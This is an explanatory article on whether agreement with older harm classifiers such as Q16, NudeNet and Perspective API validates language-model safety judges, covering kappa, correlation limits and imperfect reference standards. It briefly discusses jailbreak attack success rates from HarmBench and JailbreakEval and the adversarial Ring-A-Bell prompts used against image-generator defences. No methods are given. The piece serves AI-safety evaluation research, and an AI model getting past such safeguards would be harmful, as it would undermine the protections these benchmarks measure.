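# Is agreement with older classifiers enough to validate AI safety judges?

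## Safety judges, older classifiers and how one is used to check the other

A safety judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, prompted to decide whether an output is harmful. Safety benchmarks use such judges to label the answers and images that other AI systems produce. Researchers used to do this with older classifiers built only to detect harm, such as Perspective API for written comments or Q16 and NudeNet for images, and many still do. Researchers who rely on a new judge should give readers a reason to trust it, and a common one is that its labels agree with those of an older classifier.

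### What the labels decide

Benchmarks need automatic labels because there are so many outputs to label. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for image generators on 4,703 prompts, with ten images per prompt. Its main comparison covers two generators, each tested without a defence and with each of five defences, which comes to more than half a million images. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a research team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that wage, and at half a minute per image, labelling every image once would cost about $130,000.

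Ran and colleagues reviewed about ninety papers on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model answer a forbidden request. Prompted chat models were the most common way to judge whether an attack had worked, followed by string matching, which searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Labelling by hand had fallen to third place.

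Whatever the method, the labels are usually summarized as a flag rate, the share of all items that an instrument labels harmful. In tests of attacks, this is called the attack success rate. Ran and colleagues define it as the share of the forbidden questions asked for which the evaluator counts the attack as successful. They add that any real evaluator only approximates an ideal one that would always be correct.

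Papers rank models, attacks and defences by their flag rates. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, reports a rate for each attack on each model. For requests involving copyrighted material, an automated attack called TAP succeeded 1% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 27% against Qwen 72B Chat. No plausible labelling error would reverse that order. The gaps between attacks on a single model are much smaller. The four most successful against Vicuna 13B scored 12.0%, 11.2%, 10.0% and 10.0%. An evaluator that mislabelled three answers in a hundred for one of these attacks and none for the others could change their order.

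Researchers also use older classifiers to judge defences. Xue and colleagues tested defences on the image generator FLUX.1 Dev, counting an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They report a flag rate of 24.7% without any defence, 11.5% with their own method and 30.1% with a rival called SAFREE, which by this measure made the output less safe. Another rival, SAeUron, lowered the share of flagged images to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts with at least one flagged image among the ten from 54.0% to 57.3%.

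### How the older classifiers work

Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a comment's text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The user chooses the score above which a comment counts as toxic. The service also scores a fixed list of other attributes, including severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat (*Leveraging Multilingual Transformers for Hate Speech Detection*, 2021). *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind the service. It has about 100 million parameters and processes raw bytes instead of whole words, which makes it harder to fool with misspellings and emoji. Its developers first trained it to restore deleted stretches of text, drawn equally from web pages and a private store of 4.6 billion messages and comments. They then trained it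 on 38 million records with human toxicity labels.

Q16 began as a tool for documenting image datasets. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after a questionnaire item that asks dataset makers whether their data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space so that a picture lies close to its caption. It leaves CLIP unchanged and learns only two points in that space, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones. A new image gets the label of the closer point. To find the two points, the team used 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They took the 962 worst-rated images as inappropriate and the 712 best-rated as acceptable, and left out the rest.

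Q16 therefore outputs only yes or no, without a category. Schramowski and colleagues also intended it to flag images liberally and a person to check the results. In ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million images, it flagged 40,501, and the largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. The team advised against removing specific images on the basis of these flags. Benchmarks that calculate a flag rate directly from Q16's output skip the human check.

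NudeNet is narrower. It takes an image and returns boxes around body parts, each with a label and a confidence score. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, reports that NudeNet's makers trained it from scratch on real-world images rather than building it on a general model such as CLIP. Users have to turn the boxes into a verdict themselves, and their methods differ. Xue and colleagues keep every detection with a confidence of at least 0.6 and then look for unsafe labels. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds any of four exposed body parts. Neither rule flags violence between clothed people.

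The usual dedicated tools for classifying language models' answers are the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard, which also classifies users' prompts. Both are versions of Meta's language model Llama 2, fine-tuned for safety evaluation. They are more like safety judges than Q16 is, because they are built on a general language model, but they still count as dedicated classifiers since they were trained for this one task.

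### How safety judges work, and why researchers turn to them

A safety judge needs no special training. The researcher writes an instruction, attaches the text or image, and takes the verdict from the reply. Na and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the question that Q16 is named after and told it to answer yes or no. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B a list of ten categories, from hate to political misinformation, and asked whether an image contained any of them.

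A safety judge's verdict depends heavily on its prompt. The GPT-4 prompts that Ran and colleagues reprint include one for rating from 1 to 10 how fully an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and another for deciding only whether the answer addresses the question instead of refusing it. A polite, useless and harmless reply could count as a success under the second prompt but score near the bottom under the first. Replies can also be long and hard to sort, so Qu and colleagues trained a small extra model to classify them as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

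Researchers turn to judges mostly because the older classifiers have fixed label sets. Lei and colleagues wanted to measure propaganda, self-harm and intellectual property infringement. NudeNet has no labels for these, and Q16 has only a single category of inappropriate content, learned from rated images. Adding a category to a judge takes one more line in the prompt.

Whether an answer is harmful often depends on the request behind it, which tools built to moderate single comments do not take into account. Ran and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's moderation service can miss successful jailbreaks when the answer contains no overtly harmful wording. Length is also a limit. Lees and colleagues pre-trained Perspective's model on sequences of at most 512 bytes, or fewer than a hundred English words, while a chatbot's answer can run to pages.

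The drawback of this flexibility is that the judge's standard of harm depends partly on a prompt that one team wrote and partly on a model that its owner may update. Ran and colleagues complain that researchers had not assessed these prompts comprehensively, and that checking them against human labels brings back the labour the judge was meant to save. Comparing the judge with an older classifier avoids that labour. The classifier costs almost nothing to run on every item, and earlier papers have already accepted its results.

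### The measures

Suppose that a judge labels 1,000 outputs and that, for the moment, the truth about each of them is known.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Judge does not flag | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most of the measures in this field are ratios of these cells:

- Prevalence is the share of items that are truly harmful: 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The flag rate is 125 / 1,000 = 12.5%.
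- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful items that the judge flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of truly harmless items that it leaves unflagged: 855 / 900 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two sets of labels match: (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.71. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.75. It is zero for an instrument that flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate.

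Raw agreement can look impressive for bad reasons. A judge that flagged nothing at all would match the truth on 900 of the 1,000 items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies would produce by chance. With A for raw agreement and C for chance agreement,

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

C is the product of the two rates of "harmful" labels plus the product of the two rates of "harmless" labels: 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.80. Kappa is then (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that flags nothing gets 0, but kappa also changes with prevalence.

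In practice nobody has the true labels, so a paper that checks its judge against Q16 puts Q16's labels in the truth columns instead. Raw agreement and kappa keep their meaning because they treat both labellers alike, but sensitivity, specificity and precision no longer measure the judge's accuracy. The 80% sensitivity becomes the share of Q16's flags that the judge repeats. The 45 items that only the judge flags could be false alarms or harmful images that Q16 missed, and the table doesn't show which.

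Some papers compare whole systems instead of individual items. They compute each system's flag rate with both the judge and the older classifier, then report the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the paired rates follow a straight line.

### What "validated" can mean

A paper that calls its judge validated may be making any of three claims.

Agreement with an older classifier may mean that the judge gives similar results to an accepted tool. Na and colleagues make this argument, reporting a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's safety scores across models and settings. Similarity is useful in itself because it lets readers compare new results with old ones.

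Calling a judge valid may mean that it is right about individual items. This matters most when the labels are used directly, for instance to filter training data. To support this claim, the judge has to be compared with a reference close to the truth, which in practice means human judgments. Lei and colleagues compared their Qwen judge with human experts and found an F1 score of 0.94 on 700 images from a standard set of prompts and 0.89 on 300 images of propaganda and similar material. They also checked a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 120 cases and reported raw agreement of 84.2% and a kappa of 0.72 for its pass-or-fail verdicts. Those two figures cannot both be correct, because with only two labels and 84.2% agreement, kappa can be at most about 0.69.

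Or it may mean that the judge ranks systems correctly, which is what a benchmark needs. Two instruments can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many individual items. Lei and colleagues tested the image generator SDXL on prompts from their own dataset, using Q16 and NudeNet together and then their own judge. The older pair flagged 58.0% of the unprotected model's images and the judge flagged 84.2%. With a defence called SafetyDPO, the figures were 46.5% and 48.5%, and with the strictest setting of the team's own method, they were 9.6% and 12.4%. Both instruments put the three systems in the same order, although they must have disagreed on at least 26 in every hundred of the unprotected model's images.

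A judge can label most items correctly and still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose the judge from the table scores two systems, one with 10% harmful outputs and one with 20%. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, it flags 12.5% of the first system's outputs and 20% of the second's, which ranks them correctly. But if the second system expresses harm in an unfamiliar style and the judge catches only 30% of it, the second system's flag rate drops to 10%. The system with twice the rate of harmful outputs then looks safer, even though the judge labels 82% of that system's outputs correctly.

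Agreement with an older classifier directly shows only that the judge resembles an accepted tool on the items compared. It may also support the claims that the judge labels individual items correctly and that it ranks systems correctly. How strongly it does so depends on how often the classifier is right and whether the judge makes the same mistakes. It also depends on how rare harmful items were in the comparison and how closely the compared items resemble the outputs the judge will label later.

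## What a correlation of 0.94 between GPT-4o and Q16 measured

The correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o and Q16 comes from an appendix to a paper in which Na and colleagues introduced Safe Text Embedding Guidance, a way to make an image generator produce fewer unsafe pictures without retraining it. To compare it with rival defences, they measured violence with GPT-4o, following an earlier paper's protocol. In the appendix they checked that choice against Q16 and concluded that the strong correlation supported GPT-4o's "reliability as an evaluation metric".

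### One point per configuration

The image generators in these tests start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At many of those steps, the new method estimates what the finished picture will look like, scores the estimate for safety and shifts the prompt's numerical representation to raise the score. A setting controls the size of the shift, and larger shifts give safer pictures that look less like what the generator would have produced otherwise.

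For violence, the team ran 250 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a collection designed to get past defences, through each defence at one or more strengths. GPT-4o answered yes or no for every image. The defence success rate was the share of images it considered safe, or one minus the flag rate. The team then calculated the same rate from Q16's labels.

The correlation compares these two sets of rates. Each point is one defence at one strength, with 250 verdicts from each instrument reduced to a single rate. The paper doesn't give the number of points. For the violence test it lists six strengths of the new method, five of a variant that adjusts the picture instead of the prompt, five of a rival called DUO and three of another rival, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). That makes 19, before counting rivals with only one setting. With 20 independent points, a correlation of 0.943 would have a 95% confidence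 interval of about 0.86 to 0.98. But these points are not independent, because many are the same defence at different strengths, run on the same prompts.

The check required labels from GPT-4o and Q16 for the same images, so the team could also have counted how often the two labels matched, with no further labelling.

### Identical rates, unrelated verdicts

The rates at which two models flag images can correlate perfectly even when their verdicts on individual images are unrelated. Suppose five configurations produce 100 images each. GPT-4o and Q16 flag the same number of images in each configuration, but which images each one flags is random. On average, the labels would be as follows.

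| Configuration | Images flagged by each instrument | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% |
| B | 60 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 52% |
| C | 40 | 16 | 48 | 36 | 52% |
| D | 20 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 68% |
| E | 10 | 1 | 18 | 81 | 82% |

The two sets of flag rates are identical, so their correlation is exactly 1. But the two instruments agree on individual images only as often as they would by chance. In configuration C, that is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is zero in every row. The same flag rates could also occur with more or less agreement. The instruments each flag 40 images in configuration C, so their raw agreement could range from 20% if they flagged entirely different images to 100% if they flagged the same ones, and the correlation would still be 1.

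Pooling all 500 images hides the problem. Raw agreement is then 64.4%, and kappa rises to 0.27 only because both instruments flag more images in configuration A than in E. Anyone who checks agreement on images should therefore also calculate it within each configuration.

Real instruments would not behave quite like this, since something has to make both flag rates fall together, but the cause could be something other than a drop in violence. If stronger defences also make pictures brighter and blander, and both instruments respond to gloomy pictures, the rates will fall together whether or not either instrument can identify the violent images.

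Correlation also doesn't measure whether the two flag images at similar rates. If Q16 flagged exactly half as many images as GPT-4o in every configuration, the correlation would again be 1. But where GPT-4o flagged 80 of 100 images, Q16 would flag only 40, so they would disagree on at least 40 images.

Na and colleagues use GPT-4o only to compare configurations, so checking its agreement with Q16 across configurations is arguably right. But the configurations probably differed a great deal in safety, and even rough measures of safety will correlate well over a wide range. In the paper's tests on the generator SDXL, GPT-4o classified 4% of images as safe without a defence and 77% as safe at the strongest setting reported.

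Suppose each instrument's rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across configurations. With a correlation of 0.943, predicting Q16's rate from GPT-4o's would still leave a typical error of about 8 points (25 × √(1 − 0.943²) = 8.3). Two defences whose GPT-4o rates differ by five points could easily rank in the opposite order under Q16. Among configurations whose GPT-4o rates had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same typical error would give a correlation of about 0.5. The overall correlation is least informative about defences with similar rates, where the choice of evaluator matters most.

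### A shared question and a shared model

Q16 is named after the question that GPT-4o answered, which comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a questionnaire for people who publish datasets. *RedCaps* (2021), which describes a collection of captioned images, numbers the question Q16 in its completed questionnaire. GPT-4o's prompt keeps the word "dataset", although GPT-4o was judging individual images.

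Both instruments therefore target the same broad idea of upsetting content, and neither is specific to violence. Agreement still isn't automatic, because Q16 learned its two categories from rated pictures and never processes the sentence. Either instrument could count a picture of nudity or humiliation against a defence in the "violence" test. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to catch abusive, indecent, obscene and menacing images, and acknowledged that their notion of inappropriateness may mainly reflect the people who assembled and rated the training pictures, along with whatever CLIP had already learned. Agreement between GPT-4o and Q16 cannot show that this notion suits a test of violence. If the team had asked GPT-4o only about injuries and weapons, the correlation might well have fallen while the measurement of violence improved.

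The other link is CLIP, which both the new method and Q16 use. To reduce violence, the method lowers the CLIP similarity between the picture being generated and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". This changes features similar to those Q16 uses to classify pictures, so Q16 may rate some pictures as safe even though they look no less violent to a person. The concern applies to the new method and its variant, which account for 11 of the 19 configurations listed above. A correlation can't show whether this affected the results, so it would have to be tested separately.

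Q16 also helped select prompts for the paper, but only for a separate experiment in which the attacker had access to the model's internals. The images that Q16 re-scored came from the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

### What a second evaluator adds

The same appendix contains a better example of the practice. In the nudity tests, NudeNet both steered the method and scored the results. Na and colleagues recognized that this could bias the comparison, so they scored the images again with a classifier from the company Falcons.ai. The two sets of results differed in places, but the new method still came out safer than rivals that changed the pictures by a similar amount.

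That is useful evidence because a picture adjusted to get past NudeNet isn't especially likely to get past a classifier that someone else trained. A gain that appears under both is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of NudeNet. The second classifier doesn't have to be very accurate, but it has to respond to nudity at least somewhat, and its mistakes have to differ from NudeNet's. The method probably reduces nudity more than its rivals do, but how much more remains uncertain.

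The roles are reversed in the violence test, where CLIP steered the method and GPT-4o scored it. The main evaluator was already separate from the guidance, and Q16, which the team added, was close to it. If only Q16 had shown an improvement, readers could have suspected that the guidance had merely shifted pictures within CLIP's space. GPT-4o's verdicts are the evidence against that suspicion, so it would be circular to then treat Q16 as independent evidence that those verdicts are right. A violence classifier unrelated to CLIP would have been a stronger second check.

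Finding the same gain with a second evaluator supports a claim about the defence. But Na and colleagues drew a conclusion about GPT-4o, which depends heavily on how accurate Q16 is.

### When the evaluators disagree

Two 2026 papers by overlapping teams each score defences with both a judge and an older classifier. The judge in both is the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which sorts images into four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation, and not relevant. The last group covers pictures without the kind of content under test, which for nudity means pictures with no people. The main score in both papers is the share of images rated safe or partial violation.

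Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, present a defence that intervenes only in the parts of a picture where nudity is emerging. They argue that older classifiers assess this defence poorly. They say NudeNet can mistake swimwear and sports clothes for nudity, and that it classifies pictures that have degraded into noise as safe because it finds no body parts in them. Classifiers that use CLIP can also give noise a low risk score.

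Their results make the second complaint plausible. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 11.4% of the images from a defence called RECE, the third-lowest rate of the twelve systems. The judge found no full nudity in RECE's images, but it put 45.6% of them in the "not relevant" group, so a user who asked for a picture of a person would often not have got one.

But the choice of evaluator also determines whether the team's own defence, ASCG, appears to work. On the same prompts, NudeNet flagged 69.6% of images with ASCG and 68.4% without any defence. According to the judge, full nudity fell from 74.7% to 8.9% with ASCG. Part of the difference may come from the definition of nudity, since the share of partial violations rose from 10.1% to 44.3%, and NudeNet may flag many of those. That can't explain all of it, because full and partial violations together make up 53.2% of ASCG's images.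 At least 16 of every 100 ASCG images must therefore have been flagged by NudeNet but considered safe or irrelevant by the judge. People would have to look at those images to find out which instrument was right. The paper offers selected example pictures and no human labels, which is thin support for its statement that the judge better matches human judgment.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. It scores the same images with both the judge and an older classifier, using NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for six other categories. Using the same images matters because the rates can change with the images. For the undefended generator on Ring-A-Bell, the judge's rate of full nudity is 50.6% in this paper and 74.7% in the *ASCG* paper. Several rival defences have identical figures in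 both papers, so the most likely explanation is that the undefended images differed.

NudeNet and the judge again ranked the methods differently. On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 11.4% of images from the team's own method, EBSG, and 1.3% from a combination of two rivals, SAFREE and SGF. The judge found full nudity in 2.5% of EBSG's images and 7.6% of the rival combination's. The team warns that differences in ranking do not by themselves show which evaluator is correct about an individual image. They add that the two evaluators may have different thresholds for severity, and that a low flag rate may come from images that have lost their content.

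The paper lists both instruments' rates for the undefended generator and ten defences, which is enough to calculate the same kind of correlation that Na and colleagues reported. The rates below are Q16's flag rate and the judge's rate of full violations, on 60 prompts per category.

| Category | Correlation between Q16 and Qwen3-VL across 11 systems |
|---|---|
| Shocking content | 0.99 |
| Violence | 0.94 |
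| Hate | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.54 |
| Harassment | 0.50 |
| Illegal activity | 0.31 |

The judge and prompts are different from those behind Na and colleagues' 0.943 for GPT-4o, yet the figure for violence is almost the same. This high agreement does not extend to illegal activity, so it should not be taken as a general endorsement of the judge.

The low correlations can also depend on a single system, because so few were compared that one can determine whether a judge appears to agree with the older classifier. For self-harm, the judge found full violations in 61.7% of SAFREE's images, while Q16 flagged only 21.7%. Removing SAFREE raises the correlation from 0.54 across eleven systems to 0.95 across ten. The correlation doesn't show whether SAFREE's images depicted self-harm.

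Evaluators sometimes appear to disagree because their results are scored differently. In the self-harm category, Q16 flagged 13.3% of images from the strongest version of SLD and 55.0% of those from EBSG. The judge ranked the two methods in the same order, with full violations in 8.3% and 28.3% of images. Yet on the paper's main score, EBSG scored 58.3% and SLD 5.0%, because the judge rated 86.7% of the SLD images irrelevant and the score gives no credit for those. Whether SLD deserves credit for producing less self-harm content depends on whether the aim is only to avoid harm or also to produce a relevant picture.

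Kil, Nam and colleagues also compared the judge with people. Twenty volunteers labelled images from eight categories, and 328 images received at least three votes. With safe and partial merged into one group, the judge matched the majority on 82.6% of them. It caught 32 of the 34 images that most volunteers considered full violations, but it gave that label to 85 images in all, two and a half times as many as the human majority did. A correlation with Q16 can't replace this comparison, because it would stay the same if a judge inflated every system's rate by that factor.

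## What agreement implies about accuracy when the reference makes mistakes

If a safety judge and an older classifier give the same label to 95% of items, the judge may be right about more than 95% of the items or about far fewer. A reader who knows the classifier's error rate can at least work out a range for the judge's error rate.

### A formula for agreement

Let p be the prevalence. Write S and T for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and s and t for the classifier's. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag a share Ss of the harmful items and neither would flag a share (1 − S)(1 − s). But an image that one instrument misses may also be hard for the other. The covariance u measures this. It is the share of harmful items that both flag, minus Ss. A positive u means that the two tend to catch and miss the same harmful items. For harmless items, the covariance v is the share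 that both leave unflagged, minus Tt. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same kind of term for the shared errors of two language-model judges. Raw agreement is then

A = p[Ss + (1 − S)(1 − s) + 2u] + (1 − p)[Tt + (1 − T)(1 − t) + 2v].

Each covariance counts twice because, with S and s fixed, every extra harmful item that both the judge and the reference flag comes with another that neither flags.

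Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a classifier has 70% and 90%, and prevalence is 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, u and v are zero and the two agree on 83.6% of items. If their mistakes overlap as much as these accuracies allow, u is 0.14, v is 0.045 and they agree on 94.5%. If their mistakes overlap as little as possible, they agree on 81.5%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases. A paper reporting 94.5% agreement would look much more reassuring than one reporting 83.6%, but the only difference is that the judge repeats more of the classifier's mistakes.

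### Why the labels alone do not determine accuracy

The formula has seven unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances. The labels from the two instruments give four counts: items flagged by both, only by the judge, only by the classifier, and by neither. These counts add up to the total number of items, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine seven unknowns. Assuming that the two instruments' mistakes are unrelated removes the covariances but still leaves five unknowns.

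Suppose the judge and the classifier flag the same 90 of 1,000 outputs, the judge alone flags another 20, the classifier alone flags another 30, and neither flags the remaining 860. Raw agreement is 95% and Cohen's kappa is 0.75. Here are three of the many possible explanations for these results.

| | Judge always right | Classifier always right | Both often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 110 | 120 | 190 |
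| Judge's sensitivity | 100% | 75% | 39% |
| Judge's specificity | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 82% | 100% | 42% |
| Classifier's specificity | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| Judge's error rate | 0% | 5% | 15% |

In the last column, 25 of the 90 outputs that both instruments flagged are harmless, and 100 of the 860 that neither flagged are harmful. Each instrument is right on half of the 50 outputs where they disagree. Kappa is the same in every column because it is calculated only from the counts in the four cells. It corrects for chance agreement but can't detect shared mistakes.

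Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas two who agree completely could both be right about everything or both be wrong about everything. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this asymmetry to build alarms that work without an answer key. In one example, the creators of a benchmark and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 pairs ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. These counts alone imply that no answer key could make both graders more than about 46% accurate on all three labels.

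When there are only two possible labels, exactly one instrument is wrong on each item where they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of disagreements. In the *ASCG* paper's nudity test, NudeNet and the judge disagreed on at least 16 of every 100 defended images. By any single definition of nudity, at least one of them was wrong on 8 or more of every 100, but the labels don't show which one.

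The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with tests for diseases that no existing method diagnoses perfectly. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree well while both have poor sensitivity and specificity. If they agree poorly, the new test may be better or worse than the old one, and the FDA says there is "no statistical solution" to determining which. The FDA asks manufacturers to publish the full table and to call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Researchers who check a judge against Q16 could easily do both.

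The guidance also rejects using a better test to settle only the disagreements while counting every agreement as correct. In the last column of the table above, this would give the judge a measured error rate of 2.5% instead of 15%, because nobody would check the 125 outputs that both the judge and the reference got wrong.

### Limits on the judge's error rate

Suppose that other evidence shows how often the classifier is wrong. Let e be its error rate on the items compared, and d the share of items on which it disagrees with the judge. Let x be the share on which they disagree and the judge is right. The judge then repeats e − x of the classifier's mistakes and adds d − x of its own, so

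judge's error rate = (e − x) + (d − x) = e + d − 2x.

The share x can't be negative or larger than either e or d, so the judge's error rate lies between |e − d| and e + d, provided that e + d is at most 100%.

If the classifier is wrong on 15% of items and the judge disagrees with it on 5%, the judge is wrong on between 10% and 20%, so 95% agreement does not mean 95% accuracy. A judge that copied this classifier would agree with it on every item and be wrong on 15%, while a perfect judge would agree with it on only 85%.

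A judge's accuracy can exceed the classifier's by at most d, so a more accurate judge must disagree with the classifier and be right in more than half of the disagreements. A team that tried several prompts and kept the one that agreed most with Q16 could therefore discard the most accurate prompt in favour of one that reproduced Q16's mistakes.

High agreement with a fallible classifier also implies that the two share mistakes. The judge must repeat the classifier's errors on at least a share e − d of all items, which in this example is two thirds of those errors. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the two would disagree on a share S(1 − s) + (1 − S)s of harmful items. That is at least 1 − s, the share that the classifier misses, as long as the classifier catches at least half of them. The same reasoning applies to harmless items, so if the classifier is right about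 at least half of each kind, unrelated mistakes would produce a disagreement rate of at least e. Agreement higher than the classifier's accuracy is therefore a sign that the two share more mistakes than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, provided that the accuracy was measured on the same items or a similar sample.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the corresponding limits for sensitivity and specificity. Calculating them requires the reference's sensitivity and specificity, but no assumption about whether the two tests' mistakes are related. In one example, the reference has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of people, with positives and negatives evenly balanced. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be anything from 80% each to 100% each.

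Obradović also shows how an assumption about shared mistakes narrows the range. If the new test is more likely than not to repeat any mistake the reference makes, the upper end of the range falls from 100% to 90%, so the new test can at best be as accurate as the reference. A similar ceiling would apply in this example to a judge that inherits most of Q16's mistakes.

Such limits can be narrow in practice. Obradović reanalysed data on BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test with a published false negative rate of 15.4%, based on comparison with laboratory PCR tests. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the true rate was between 20% and 23.9%, so the published figure was too low. The upper limit applies if the rapid test missed every infection that PCR missed, because it then detected 90% × 84.6% = 76.1% of all infections.

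### Limits on correlations

A similar limit applies to correlations between flag rates. Let a be the correlation between the judge's and the classifier's flag rates, and b the correlation between the classifier's rates and the rates that people would give, all across the same systems. The correlation between the judge's rates and people's must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Na and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o and Q16. If Q16's rates correlated 0.6 with people's, a figure assumed here for illustration, the correlation between GPT-4o and people could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.83. It would be 0.57, the middle of that range, if the part of GPT-4o's variation that Q16 doesn't explain were unrelated to people's judgments.

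Each correlation is the cosine of an angle, and adding and subtracting the angles gives the limits. A correlation of 0.943 is an angle of about 19 degrees and 0.6 is about 53 degrees, so the angle between GPT-4o and people is between 34 and 73 degrees. This is why a correlation that looks almost perfect still allows a wide range of agreement with people. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.8 between GPT-4o and people, Q16 would have to correlate about 0.95 with people.

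### How an imperfect reference distorts apparent accuracy

Medical researchers use the term "gold standard bias" for the difference between a test's true accuracy and its accuracy as measured against an imperfect reference. Whether this bias makes a new test look better or worse than it is depends largely on whether the test and the reference make the same mistakes.

Typhoid is a clear example because its usual reference test, blood culture, misses about half of cases but gives almost no false positives. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical calculation in which 20% of patients have typhoid and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

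Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have typhoid, and blood culture detects 100 of them. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, the new test detects 80 of those 100, so its apparent sensitivity is correct. Its apparent specificity, 82.2%, is too low because the new test also detects 80 typhoid patients whom culture missed, and these count as false alarms.

Now suppose that the results of the two tests correlate at 0.4 among patients with typhoid. The new test still detects 160 of the 200 patients, but this now includes 96 of the 100 that culture detects and 64 of the 100 that culture misses. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 96% although it detects no more patients. A safety judge's apparent sensitivity would rise in the same way if Q16 caught only the most blatant images and these were also the easiest for the judge.

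Storey and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different reference, which had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. When the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, the new test's apparent sensitivity was only 51%, because many of the reference's positives were healthy people whom the new test correctly cleared. When the mistakes had a correlation of 0.7 among both sick and healthy patients, the apparent sensitivity was 78.6%. This was close to the true 80% only because two biases happened to cancel out, and the apparent specificity was still too high, at 98.3% instead of 90%.

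*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated both situations with a classifier that labeled 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases correctly. The reference mislabeled 10% of each. When the mistakes were unrelated, the classifier's apparent accuracy was 74%. When the classifier repeated every mistake in the reference, its apparent accuracy was 90%. Precision was even further off. At a prevalence of 10%, shared mistakes made a true precision of 31% appear to be 65%.

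In the worst case Foody simulated, the classifier was right only half the time, no better than random guessing. The reference was wrong in about 30% of cases, and the classifier again repeated all of those mistakes. The two agreed on 80% of cases, and their Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels, reached 0.65. A model could produce this much agreement if it reacted to the same irrelevant feature as the reference, whereas random guessing couldn't because its mistakes would be unrelated to the reference's.

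These simulations are deliberately extreme, since real instruments rarely share all their mistakes or none. But they show that agreement can understate a judge's accuracy at 74% and overstate it at 90%, so we can't infer the direction of the bias from the agreement figure.

### Corrections that depend on unrelated mistakes

If the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known and its mistakes are unrelated to the new test's, only three unknowns remain, and the table's three numbers determine them. The biostatistician Staquet and colleagues published formulas for this case. For sensitivity, with every quantity expressed as a share of all items, the formula is

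corrected sensitivity = (judge's flag rate × t − share that only the judge flags) / (classifier's flag rate − (1 − t)).

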